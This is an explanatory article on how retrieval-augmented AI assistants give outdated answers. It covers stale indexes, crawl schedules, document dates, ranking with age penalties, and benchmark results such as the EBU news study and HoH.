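# Outdated Information in AI Systems That Retrieve Documents, and How Confident Their Answers Should Be

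## What it means for an AI system's information to expire

Information in an AI system expires when the world changes and the system's copy of the information does not. The system may have learned the old fact in training or retrieved it from a document just before answering. Either way, it states the fact in the present tense, and the reader usually has no sign of its age. For example, Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him by the end of May, when Finnish and Dutch broadcasters asked several AI assistants "Who is the Pope?" ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all answered "Francis". Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death, and it cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on him for both claims.

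These answers come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, drawn from real audience searches, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test. Journalists rated 2,709 answers, judging each by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. They found at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers, and significant problems with accuracy in 20%.

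The 20% combines outdated answers with other accuracy problems. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the study, describes the figure as covering both "hallucinated details and outdated information", and it also includes altered quotations and misreadings of current sources. The full report lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems but gives no count. Most of the 45% has even less to do with outdated information, since the largest cause was sourcing (31%), for example a citation that did not contain the claim. The assistants also ran on models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that are now well behind the best ones.

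The EBU wanted to repeat the exercise on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures as the evidence for the EBU's demands. Other groups have tested newer assistants in the meantime. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six commercial chatbots in February 2026 with 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reporting. The three best systems answered between 93.7% and 95.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly, though scores were 16 to 17 points lower in a parallel test with free-form answers. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant or answered from a related but different source. When it had the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer.

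That is a large improvement, but the Stanford audit mostly doesn't test facts that have replaced other facts, because a detail from this morning's news usually has no earlier version to confuse it with. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first benchmark report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to testing this. The charity's staff repeatedly put 22 questions to leading chatbots. The answers were mostly accurate, but some chatbots presented an old policy or figure as current.

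*AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones*, an article on the search-marketing trade site Search Engine World, reports the most direct but least formal test. In July 2026, the writer put 50 questions to 15 assistants in German and English. Forty-four questions concerned facts that had recently changed, and six were controls where nothing had. The writer scored 242 of the 1,500 answers (16%) as outdated or wrong, all of them on changed facts, which makes the error rate about 18% without the controls. No assistant invented a change. Results ranged from no errors for Claude to 52 in 100 answers for Copilot. One person's scoring of 50 hand-picked questions cannot support a precise rate, and at least one of the 242 answers was wrong without being outdated, a tax allowance that matched neither the old value nor the new one. Still, the errors clearly lean towards old information. For instance,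 Mistral's assistant gave the 2026 price of Germany's national rail pass as €49, which was the 2024 price, when the pass cost €63.

### Retrieval as a cure for ageing models

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. This parametric memory stops changing when training ends, so every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date where its knowledge ends. The cutoff a developer states can differ from the actual one. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) wrote that such models "cannot easily expand or revise their memory". To address this, they proposed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model a second memory made of ordinary text that people can read and edit.

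The system works in two stages. Before any question arrives, the builders prepare a corpus, the collection of documents it will search. Lewis and colleagues took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut it into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A small neural network, the encoder, turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts about similar things close together. The searchable set of vectors is the index. When a question comes in, a second encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system picks out the handful of passages whose vectors match it best. A language model then reads the question together with those passages and writes the answer. In one of the paper's two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

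$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z), \qquad p_\eta(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\big)$$

where $z$ runs over the $k$ retrieved passages, and $\mathbf{d}(z)$ and $\mathbf{q}(x)$ are the vectors of the passage and the question. The first factor measures how well a passage matches the question. The second is the probability that the model, having read that passage, writes $y$. Most present-day systems skip the sum and simply paste the retrieved passages into the model's input, but the order of work is the same. Time has no term of its own anywhere in the formula. A passage that stopped being true two years ago scores as well as a current one if the wording fits the question equally well.

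Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing a model's document index would update its answers. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the same trained model who held each one (for example, "Who is the President of Peru?"), once with a Wikipedia index from each date.

| Index | Correct for the 2016 office-holders | Correct for the 2018 office-holders |
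|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

This is good proof, as the paper claims, that an operator can update a system's knowledge without retraining. But the 4% is as important as the 68%. The model was identical in all four cells, so whether its answers were current depended almost entirely on the age of the index attached to it.

Retrieval adds a second way for a system to be out of date. A model on its own has only a training cutoff, but a RAG system also has the date of its index, which may be older than the cutoff. A company can connect a model that finished training this spring to a document store that nobody has refreshed for two years, and retrieval will then make some answers older than they would have been without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) states that retrieval helps only when the evidence is still valid.

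Updating the index also doesn't remove what the model learned in training. On one question set, the 2020 system answered 11.8% of questions correctly even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This was seen as an advantage at the time. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term "parametric leakage" for answers that come from the model's training instead of the retrieved text. If such an answer is based on an old fact, it is expired even when the system has retrieved an up-to-date document.

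### Several dates for one document

Suppose an online shop gives customers 30 days to return goods, a rule it published on a web page in March 2024. On 20 June 2026, the shop announces on a new page that the limit will drop to 14 days on 1 July. On 10 July, a customer asks the shop's AI assistant how long they have to return something, and the assistant answers "30 days".

The publication date is when a document was issued, which is March 2024 for the old page and 20 June for the new one. The validity period is the time during which a rule applies. It ended on 30 June for the old rule and began on 1 July for the new one. The question date is the date the customer is asking about, here 10 July. Replacing one rule with another is called supersession. The old page is now a stale document, meaning a genuine page whose validity period ended before the question date.

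A system that always prefers the newest document will sometimes give the wrong answer. In this example, it would have been right on 10 July but wrong on 25 June, when the newest page was already online but the old rule still applied. The date that matters may also differ from the day the question is asked. If the shop applies the rule that was in force on the day of purchase, a customer who bought something on 28 June and asks on 10 July needs the old page, which gives the correct answer of "30 days".

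Confidence can become outdated too. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Through June, the assistant could justifiably give "30 days" with near certainty. On 1 July the answer became wrong, but the assistant's confidence didn't change because nothing inside the system had changed.

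### Invented answers and expired ones

The word "hallucination" is misleading for expired answers, though people often use it for any false answer from an AI system. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes factuality errors, which contradict the real world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the text the model was given. An invented answer often contains both. An assistant that reads the old returns page and answers "30 days" makes only a factuality error, because its answer matches a genuine document.

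This matters because much of the testing that developers do on RAG systems is for faithfulness. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, in which human annotators judge whether the source supports what a model has written. This test catches made-up facts and citations to irrelevant pages. But an annotator who compares "30 days" with the old returns page has to mark the statement as supported. To tell whether the page still applies, the annotator would need something that is not on it, such as the new policy or at least the date the old one lapsed.

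The possible answers on 10 July come apart like this:

| Answer | Retrieved page | Does the page support it? | Correct on 10 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | New policy | Yes | Yes |
| 30 days | Old policy | Yes | No |
| 14 days | Old policy | No | Yes |
| 60 days | Either | No | No |

A source check passes the first two rows, including the expired answer, and fails the others. It fails the third row even though the model got the rule right, because the model ignored the old page and answered from memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* would class that answer as a grounding violation, an answer that the system's documents don't support, whether or not it is true.

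The EBU's journalists found real cases that fit the second row. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors that accompanies the study, includes an answer in which Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. Copilot had accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024, and the alliance had 32 members when CBC asked. In another case, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. The study could detect such answers only because its questionnaire had separate questions about accuracy and about support from the cited source.

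ChatGPT's answer about the Pope looks similar but has a different cause. According to the Toolkit, the source ChatGPT cited contained the right information, so checking the source would have caught the error. Deleting old articles from the index would have fixed the NATO answer but not the answer about the Pope.

### Where the old refund policy can get in

The wrong answer about refunds can also have several causes, and the customer sees the same two words in each case. The shop may have left the old page online without a note that it no longer applies. The assistant's index may hold a copy of the site from 15 June, before the new page existed. Or the index may hold both pages, and the search may rank the old one first because its wording is closer to the customer's question.

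Even if the search returns both pages, the model may follow the wrong one. It may also ignore the documents and answer from parametric memory, since web pages and forum posts repeated the 30-day rule for two years before training ended. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations could be relying on a note it wrote in May, "returns: 30 days". A subtler failure can occur when the model has the wrong date. If it thinks it is still June, it will read both pages correctly, see that the new rule starts on 1 July, and give the old one.

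The last place to deal with outdated information is the wording of the answer. An assistant that cannot tell which rule applies could add the date of the page it used, or decline to answer. The assistants in the EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, about 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC round.

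## How a search index falls behind its sources

A search index contains copies of documents, and a copy changes only when the system fetches the document again. An old copy can remain at any of the several steps between a website and an assistant's answer.

### From the source to the stored answer

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Most sites do not notify crawlers of changes, so the crawler has to keep going back to check. Each visit uses bandwidth, and *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that have not changed. Operators therefore limit how often the crawler returns. In the shop example, if the crawler visits on 15 June and next returns on 15 July, the index will have only the old 30-day rule for the first two weeks of July.

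Deleted pages are harder to handle than changed ones. If the shop takes the old page down, the crawler's next request returns an error, and the system has to respond by removing its copy. Operators have some reason to hesitate, since a page can also fail to load because the server is briefly down, but a system that ignores failed requests will keep its copy of the deleted page forever.

Many company systems have no crawler and rely on staff to upload files. In *MobileRAG* (2025), a design for searching documents on a phone, the user or an application has to pick out obsolete documents before the system can purge them, so any that are missed stay in the index. One of the failures simulated in *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark that deliberately damages a collection of 182,546 documents, is an old value that nobody removed after a policy change. A language model wrote the damaged documents, so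 the benchmark can't show how common this failure is in practice.

*LENS* (2026) tested what happens when an operator adds documents without rebuilding the index. Two RAG systems that depended on the old index lost most of their ability to answer questions about the new material. Two others searched the raw files, and their accuracy barely changed (up 0.8 points for one, down 2.4 for the other). Searching raw files removes the indexing delay, but if the files are copies of web pages, the crawl delay remains.

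After fetching a document, the system splits it into passages. Suppose the old returns page filled twelve passages and a shorter version at the same address fills nine. If the system overwrites the passages one at a time, the last three old passages stay in the index, and one of them may contain the 30-day rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, therefore recommends deleting every passage with the document's ID before inserting the new ones. This works when the owner edits a page in place, but the shop published its new policy at a new address, so the two pages have different IDs and the index keeps both.

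Duplicates cause similar trouble. On 30 August 2026, the American public radio network NPR published a story by Huo (2026), *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, and local stations such as WGCU and Michigan Public carried it on their own sites. If NPR corrected its version, an index could still return a station's uncorrected copy. A filter that discards nearly identical passages could remove such copies, but it could also mistake an update for a repeat and reject a new passage that says "14 days" because an old one says "30 days". *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) compared restatements of a fact with changes to it, such as a service moving from port 8000 to port 8080. On average, the vectors of the changed facts were closer to the original than those of the restatements, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does.

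The encoder then turns each passage into a vector, which may not be searchable immediately if the database is spread over several machines. If developers replace the encoder, the system makes question vectors with the new one while the stored document vectors still come from the old one, so the two no longer match properly. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this problem in systems that keep training their encoder, where recomputing the vectors of billions of documents is impractical. Developers either rebuild the index from time to time or stop training the part that encodes documents. Otherwise, the search can fail to find text in the index even when that text is current.

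The last stage is the cache, which stores recent results so that the system doesn't have to repeat work. If a customer asked on 30 June about returns and the system saved its answer, it may tell another customer "30 days" on 2 July without searching again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that run continuously, points out that removing a document from the index leaves its influence in cached prompts and summaries.

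These delays add up. If a system crawls every 30 days, updates its index each night and keeps answers for a week, an old answer can last about 38 days (30 + 1 + 7) even when every part works as designed. This worst case occurs when the shop changes its page just after a visit and someone asks the question just before the updated index goes live, so the system keeps the old answer for another week.

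### How often a copy is current

Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated how much staleness the crawl schedule causes by itself in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, a paper from 2000 based on Stanford's own copy of the web. They assumed that a page changes at random moments, independently of its earlier changes, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day. This is called a Poisson process. The crawler refreshes its copy every $I$ days. The probability that the page has not changed $t$ days after a refresh is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the copy is current:

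$$F = \frac{1}{I}\int_0^I e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda I}}{\lambda I}$$

For a page that changes every 90 days on average and a crawler that returns every 30 days, $\lambda I$ is 1/3 and $F$ is about 0.85. That sounds good, but RAG systems usually read several documents at once. If an answer draws on five such documents, and they change independently, the chance that all five copies are current is $0.85^5$, or about 44%. The chance that at least one is stale is therefore about 56%. The same calculation for other schedules gives:

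| Refresh interval | Share of time one copy is current | Chance that at least one of five is stale |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 63% | 90% |
| 30 days | 85% | 56% |
| 7 days | 96% | 18% |
| 1 day | 99.4% | 3% |

In the first row, the crawler visits as often as the page changes, but the indexed copy is still sometimes out of date. Changes come at random, so some visits find nothing new and some changes happen right after a visit. Regular timing also helps. If the crawler made the same number of visits at random moments, $F$ would be $1/(1+\lambda I)$, which is 75% instead of 85% for the 30-day schedule.

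A crawler with limited capacity also has to choose which pages to revisit, and favoring those that change most often can leave more of its copies out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina considered five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and a crawler that can make five visits a day. To keep as many copies current as possible, the crawler should never visit the fastest-changing page, because any copy of it goes stale almost at once. For a collection of 100 million pages refreshed monthly, they estimated that visiting pages in proportion to how often they change would keep 12% of the copies current, compared with 57% for visiting all pages equally often and 62% for the best schedule.

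The crawl schedule that keeps the largest share of copies current gives up on pages that change quickly, so it is a poor choice for an assistant that people ask about prices or train delays. If the goal is instead to minimize the average age of the copies, the best schedule visits fast-changing pages slightly more often than the rest. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) describes later work that also gave more weight to important pages.

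### Where the formula's assumptions fail

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption that pages change at random by crawling about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. The gaps between changes closely matched what the assumption predicts, at least for pages with enough recorded changes to test. But four months was too short to learn much about pages that rarely change, such as a typical returns policy.

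Rules also tend to change on set dates. If a new rule starts on 1 July, a monthly crawler that visits on 2 July misses it for a day, while one that visits on 30 June misses it for a month. Ordinary pages also change more at some times than others. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance* cites a large study that found most web pages are modified during American working hours, Monday to Friday. Li, Cline and Loguinov (2016), in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, extended the analysis to changes and refreshes that do not follow a Poisson process. In practice, the crawler has to estimate even the average rate of change from limited evidence, because each visit shows only whether the page has changed since the last one, not how many times.

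The assumption that the five documents change independently matters more for the 56%. Documents about the same subject often change for the same reason. If one decision changed all five pages on the same day, and the crawler refreshed them together, the chance of finding any stale copy would fall to 15%. But whenever one copy was stale, all five would be, and they would agree with each other, so a model that checks its sources for agreement would not detect the problem.

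The timing of questions also depends on when pages change. *Learning to Crawl* (2019) measures the share of requests that receive a fresh copy, which is closer to what users care about than an average over time, but it assumes that requests are independent of page changes. Customers are more likely to ask about a returns policy just after hearing that it has changed, when the copy is most likely to be old, so $F$ is too high for such questions.

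The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it counts a copy as stale after any change to the page, even a new phone number in the footer. If only one change in ten affects the returns rule, the rule changes at a tenth of the page's rate, and the 30-day schedule keeps it current about 98% of the time. The 56% is best read as an illustration of how small risks add up over several documents, not as an estimate of how many answers are wrong.

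### Faithful copies of neglected pages

Suppose the shop never takes down its old returns page or marks it as replaced. A crawler that visits every minute will then have a perfect copy of the wrong rule. The formula counts this copy as current because Cho and Garcia-Molina define "up to date" as matching the source, whether or not the source is correct. If owners keep only 90% of their pages correct, no crawl schedule can raise the share of correct copies above that.

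Even well-maintained news archives contain many pages of this kind. The CBC story that Copilot used for its answer about NATO was correct in 2023, and newsrooms do not normally rewrite old stories when the facts change. Fetching the story again would have returned the same text.

The two problems therefore need different repairs. An operator can fix a stale copy by crawling more often, clearing the cache or rebuilding the index. The owner of a neglected page has to correct or label it, or else the system has to record when the page's contents apply. Some operators set documents to expire automatically after a fixed time, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests for news and market data. This removes old pages whether or not they are still right. That is reasonable for share prices, but it would also remove the text of a ten-year-old law that is still in force.

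### Where a document's date comes from

A system needs a date to tell an old page from a new one, and most pages have several. The visible text often includes one, but it may not mark the event a reader would assume. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) has 28 September in its text and 26 September in its web address, and it summarises a Politico article with 25 September in its address. All three dates may be correct for different events, such as the original publication, a reader's submission and the posting on Slashdot. The facts in the article could be older than any of them.

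Such dates can differ widely, as they do for Cho and Garcia-Molina's paper. One copy has the date 25 October 1999 on its first page, and the conference version is from 2000. A listing on the site Sciweavers gives 1 August 2010 as the date it was "updated", so a system that trusted that field would date the paper ten years too late. The listing also gives its own age as "15 years 8 months", which was true only around April 2026, when a visitor or a crawler loaded the page. Relative dates like this, or "yesterday" in a news story, become wrong once a system stores them.

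Many pages also carry dates in their markup, the code that browsers and crawlers read but visitors don't see. Software can use these dates more easily, but they contain mistakes too. WGCU's copy of the NPR story has two publication times on the same day, 03:00 and 07:00. The first is labelled as Universal Time, but it is probably a mislabelled local time, because summer time on the American east coast is exactly four hours behind Universal Time. A four-hour error rarely matters, but around midnight it moves a document to a different day. Other pages have no date in their markup at all. Full Fact's first benchmark report has none, and its introduction says a BBC interview happened "recently", which doesn't tell someone reading the report years later when the interview took place.

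A web server can send a "last modified" date with a page. For a simple file, this is when someone last saved it. For a page that the server assembles on request, it may be the time of the request. Moving a site to new software can also give every page the same new date. Sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers, can include a modification date for each page, but some sites update these dates automatically even when the content hasn't changed. For this reason, *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* treats signals from servers as useful but unreliable, and its method accounts for the errors when scheduling visits.

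When a page has no other date information, the system still has the crawl time. This proves that the page existed by then, but not when it was written. If the system uses the crawl time as the document's date, a 2006 page fetched this morning will be dated today.

A correct date can also be lost before it reaches the model. The date is usually at the top of a page, so when the system splits the page into passages, only the first passage contains it unless the system copies it to the others. Even a reliable modification date does not show when a rule applies. If the shop had changed the layout of its old returns page in late June, that page would have a later modification date than the new policy, and a search that favours recent documents would rank the old rule above the new one.

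### Before and after a correction

Full Fact (2026) tested how corrections reach chatbots and published the results on 28 August. Starting in February, the charity's staff asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images circulating online, just before it published fact checks on them. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. When they asked again after the fact checks were published, some chatbots had corrected their answers within days and cited Full Fact's article, while others still gave false information.

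The correction did not exist before publication, so the errors from that period are mostly not a sign of an outdated index. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, described the same situation in its June 2025 audit of 11 chatbots. False claims spread quickly, and the chatbots found them before accurate reporting was available. A faster crawler might make this worse by picking up the false claims sooner.

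Among the later answers, the successful corrections show that a new article can get from a publisher's website into a chatbot's answer within days, far quicker than the six months new pages sometimes took to enter search engines in 1999. The failures are harder to explain because Full Fact could see only the answers. The article may not have been in the index, the search may have ranked it too low, or the model may have read it and followed another source. Testers sometimes do not even know which index they are testing. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* audited how AI models discuss Iran in Persian, but the researchers had to rebuild the study and run it again after discovering that their testing platform had used its own search index for some of the models.

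Some evidence suggests that the main difficulty with fact checks is finding the right document. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that when researchers gave models a curated database of summaries from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. However, most of the claims were older than the test, so the database already contained the answers. A live index often does not contain them in the first hours after a false claim appears.

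## How search ranks and orders old and new documents

Suppose the index is up to date and contains both of the shop's returns pages. A customer asks, "How long do I have to return something?" Keyword search, for which BM25 is the standard formula, scores each page by which of the question's words it contains, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the page's length. Both pages contain "return", and the question contains neither "30" nor "14", so the number of days has almost no effect on the score. Embedding search has the same problem, because changing the number barely changes a page's vector. Incidental differences in wording then determine which page comes first.

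*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks an outdated version of a fact first. The test used 468 facts from the database Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The store held every version of each fact as a separate sentence, and each question asked for the current one. The first result was outdated for 59% of questions with BM25 and 53% with embeddings. Since each fact had about two versions, picking one at random would do about as well.

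Search can also mix up versions of longer documents. *VersionRAG* (2025) proposes a system that tracks document versions and compares it with plain retrieval. On questions about a particular version, plain retrieval mixed passages from several versions and got 55% right, while the version-tracking system got all of them right.

### The HoH benchmark

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a much larger test from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia between June and November 2024. They ran a diff algorithm, which compares two versions of a file, and found about 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences. They then used simple rules to remove spelling corrections, swapped pronouns and other edits that clearly didn't change the facts, which left 943,142 pairs. From these, a small language model trained on human-labelled examples picked out 133,973 pairs in which a fact had changed. The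 model was right about 97% of the time on test examples.

For each pair of old and new sentences, a larger model wrote a question with two contradictory answers, one from each sentence. After automatic quality checks, the benchmark had 96,124 questions. One of them is "Who is the current Master of the Horse?" The holder of this post in the British royal household was Lord de Mauley in the June snapshot and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July one.

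Some of the questions are less natural. One asks which opponent Jamaica's football team had just played when an editor last updated its table of caps and goals. A Wikipedia edit also doesn't prove that the world has changed, since the editor may have corrected a mistake or added old news. But the method produces far more questions than people could write by hand, and it records both the outdated answer and the current one.

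The researchers put 219,463 current and past versions of the articles into a search engine and tried 10,000 of the questions. With ordinary keyword search, the top five results included at least one outdated document for 88.4% of questions and at least one current document for 87.1%. Adding a penalty for age reduced the figure for outdated documents to 49.5%, but it also reduced the figure for current ones to 70.2%. Even the top 50 results included a current document for only 83% of questions with the penalty, compared with 96% without it.

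The paper doesn't give the penalty's settings, but the benchmark's dates suggest why it hurt the ranking of current documents. The test used 1 November 2024 as the current date. The correct article on the Master of the Horse was dated 1 July, so it was penalized for being four months old. Less relevant articles edited in October could then rank above it.

After this first search, the system cut the documents into passages and ranked the passages with BGE-M3, an embedding model. The researchers also tried adding a reranker, a second model that reads the question and a passage together before scoring how well they match. In a separate comparison, they tested two retrieval methods that account for time, TempRALM and MRAG.

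| Method | Questions with a current result in the top five | Questions with an outdated result in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Keyword search with age penalty | 70.2% | 49.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 73.1% | 55.1% |
| BGE-M3 with reranker | 77.5% | 56.8% |
| TempRALM | 47.3% | 24.0% |
| MRAG | 31.8% | 5.7% |

The first two rows count whole documents and the others count passages, so they are not strictly comparable, but they all show the same pattern. The reranker found more current passages and more outdated ones, because it was better at identifying what a passage was about but not when it was true. MRAG removed nearly all the outdated passages but lost more than half of the current ones.

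### How an age penalty buries a valid document

HoH's search engine runs on Elasticsearch, a common search program, and uses a type of penalty called Gaussian decay. According to Elastic's *Function score query*, a page of the program's documentation, the search engine by default multiplies a document's text score by

$$S = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,|d-d_0|-o)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = -\frac{s^2}{2\ln c}$$

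Here $d$ is the document's date, $d_0$ is a reference date (normally today) and $o$ is an optional grace period with no penalty. The operator chooses a scale $s$ and the factor $c$ that a document of that age should get, which is 0.5 unless the operator changes it. With no grace period, the formula for a document of age $a$ simplifies to

$$S = 2^{-(a/s)^2}$$

Suppose the shop sets the scale to one year. On 10 July 2026, the old returns page is about 28 months old, so its factor is 0.023. The new page is 20 days old and has a factor of almost 1, so it correctly ranks well above the old one.

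Now suppose the shop also has a guarantee page from July 2023 that promises free repairs for two years, and the promise still applies. A customer asks how long the guarantee lasts. The guarantee page fits the question well and has a text score of 12. A June 2026 announcement about new kettles briefly mentions the guarantee and scores 3. The guarantee page is three years old, so its factor is $2^{-9}$, or 1/512, and its final score is about 0.02. The kettle announcement keeps almost all of its 3 points. If there are at least five recent pages like it, the guarantee page won't be in the top five.

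Elasticsearch offers two other curves, which give these factors with the same one-year scale:

| Age of document | Gaussian | Exponential | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 years | 0.002 | 0.125 | 0 |

The exponential curve lowers the scores of old documents less, but the guarantee page would still rank below the kettles, with a score of 1.5. With a longer scale of five years, the Gaussian factor for the guarantee page is 0.78, which puts it well ahead of the kettles. But the old returns page then gets 0.86, so it will outrank the new policy whenever its wording fits the question about 16% better. No single scale suits both pages, because the formula depends only on their ages, and the older page is the one that still applies.

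Changing the reference date doesn't help either. If the day of purchase determines which returns page applies, a purchase on 28 June falls under the old page. But the new page, published on 20 June, is much closer to that date, so the formula penalises it less. Documents without a date get a factor of 1, so the formula doesn't penalise them, however old they are.

For some tasks, newer documents are not more relevant. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested a recency score at a range of weights in a system that suggests papers to cite. At every weight, the system generally found fewer of the right papers than it did without the score.

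### Old and new documents in the same prompt

A system can also show the model several dated documents and let it work out which one to follow. FreshPrompt, an early version of this method from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), sends the user's question to Google and lists each result with its source, date, title and a short extract. The list runs from oldest to newest, so the newest result is closest to the question at the end of the prompt. Five worked examples at the start show the model how to reason from such a list to an up-to-date answer.

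The researchers tested FreshPrompt on 500 questions from FreshQA, a set of 600 they wrote. Some questions have answers that never change, some have answers that change over several years, and others have answers that change within a year or less. The rest contain a false premise, such as asking what Donald Trump posted in his first tweet of 2022, when he did not tweet that year. In April 2023, GPT-4 answered 28.6% correctly by itself and 75.6% with FreshPrompt, under a strict standard that allowed no false or outdated details. On the fastest-changing questions, FreshPrompt raised its score from 12.0% to 59.2%.

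Most of this gain came from having search results at all. In a test with undated extracts, GPT-4 scored 74.8% when they ran from oldest to newest, 74.0% in Google's order and 72.4% in random order, a range of only 12 questions out of 500. The number of results mattered more than their order. The full method scored 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with fifteen. But FreshQA did not deliberately pair each current answer with an outdated one, so these scores don't measure how well GPT-4 chose between the two.

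HoH tests this choice. Its prompt gives today's date and, like FreshPrompt, the date of each document. It asks for an up-to-date answer and tells the model to reply "Unsure" if it is not sure. A correct answer earns 1 point, "Unsure" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. Ouyang and colleagues call every wrong answer "harmful", whatever the subject. With the full system, including the search engine and its age penalty, the best of three open models scored 51.7 out of 100.

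The researchers then chose the passages themselves, to separate the model's mistakes from the search engine's. They compared outdated passages with distractors, which are about a similar subject but don't contain the answer. Each prompt in the table below contained three passages, ordered by how well they matched the question. The researchers tested GPT-4o on a smaller set of 1,000 questions, without the condition in the last column.

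| Model | Current passage and two distractors | Current passage, outdated passage and one distractor | Outdated passage and two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 67.0 | −67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 48.2 | −64.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1 | 34.6 | −60.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 63.3 | – |

Replacing one distractor with an outdated passage lowered every model's score by more than 20 points, even though the correct answer was still among the passages and each passage had a date. Adding more distractors had little effect by comparison. Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.1 with one distractor and 88.0 with six.

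The scores in the last column are negative because the models rarely replied "Unsure". On these questions, a search that found only an outdated document was much worse than no search. Given only an outdated passage and two distractors, Llama 3.1 70B answered wrongly 81% of the time. With no documents, it answered wrongly 29% of the time and mostly replied "Unsure". For Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding error rates were 69% and 2%.

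HoH did not ask the models for a probability, so these errors are confident only in that the model didn't reply "Unsure". The prompts also contained little to suggest that the information was outdated. Most human readers would also believe a few-months-old article that names the Master of the Horse if nothing else in the prompt contradicted it.

The order of the passages had a large effect, but not the same one for every model. With just one current and one outdated passage in the prompt, the scores were:

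| Model | Newest first | Oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 71.4 |

FreshPrompt puts the oldest documents first, which works well for GPT-4o and Qwen but makes both Llama models perform worse. A developer who switches models could therefore make answers more outdated without changing the documents or the search.

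Murshed found a similar effect in a test where the system compared the dates of the two best matches and put the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with a current first result from 46% to 93%. But when the statements were given to the models without their dates, the reordering lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy from 56% to 33% and raised GLM-4.6's only from 61% to 68%. Reversing the order of the results turned Qwen's loss into a gain, which fits the finding in HoH that a smaller Qwen model did better with the newest passage last.

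When the prompt included the year of each statement, both models answered about 95% of questions correctly, and reordering the results made almost no difference. These results look much better than those from HoH, where outdated passages seriously harmed answers even though dates were visible. This may be because Murshed's statements are single sentences with different years, whereas HoH uses longer passages whose dates may be only a month apart. Company documents and web pages are probably closer to HoH in these respects.

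### When the date itself affects the ranking

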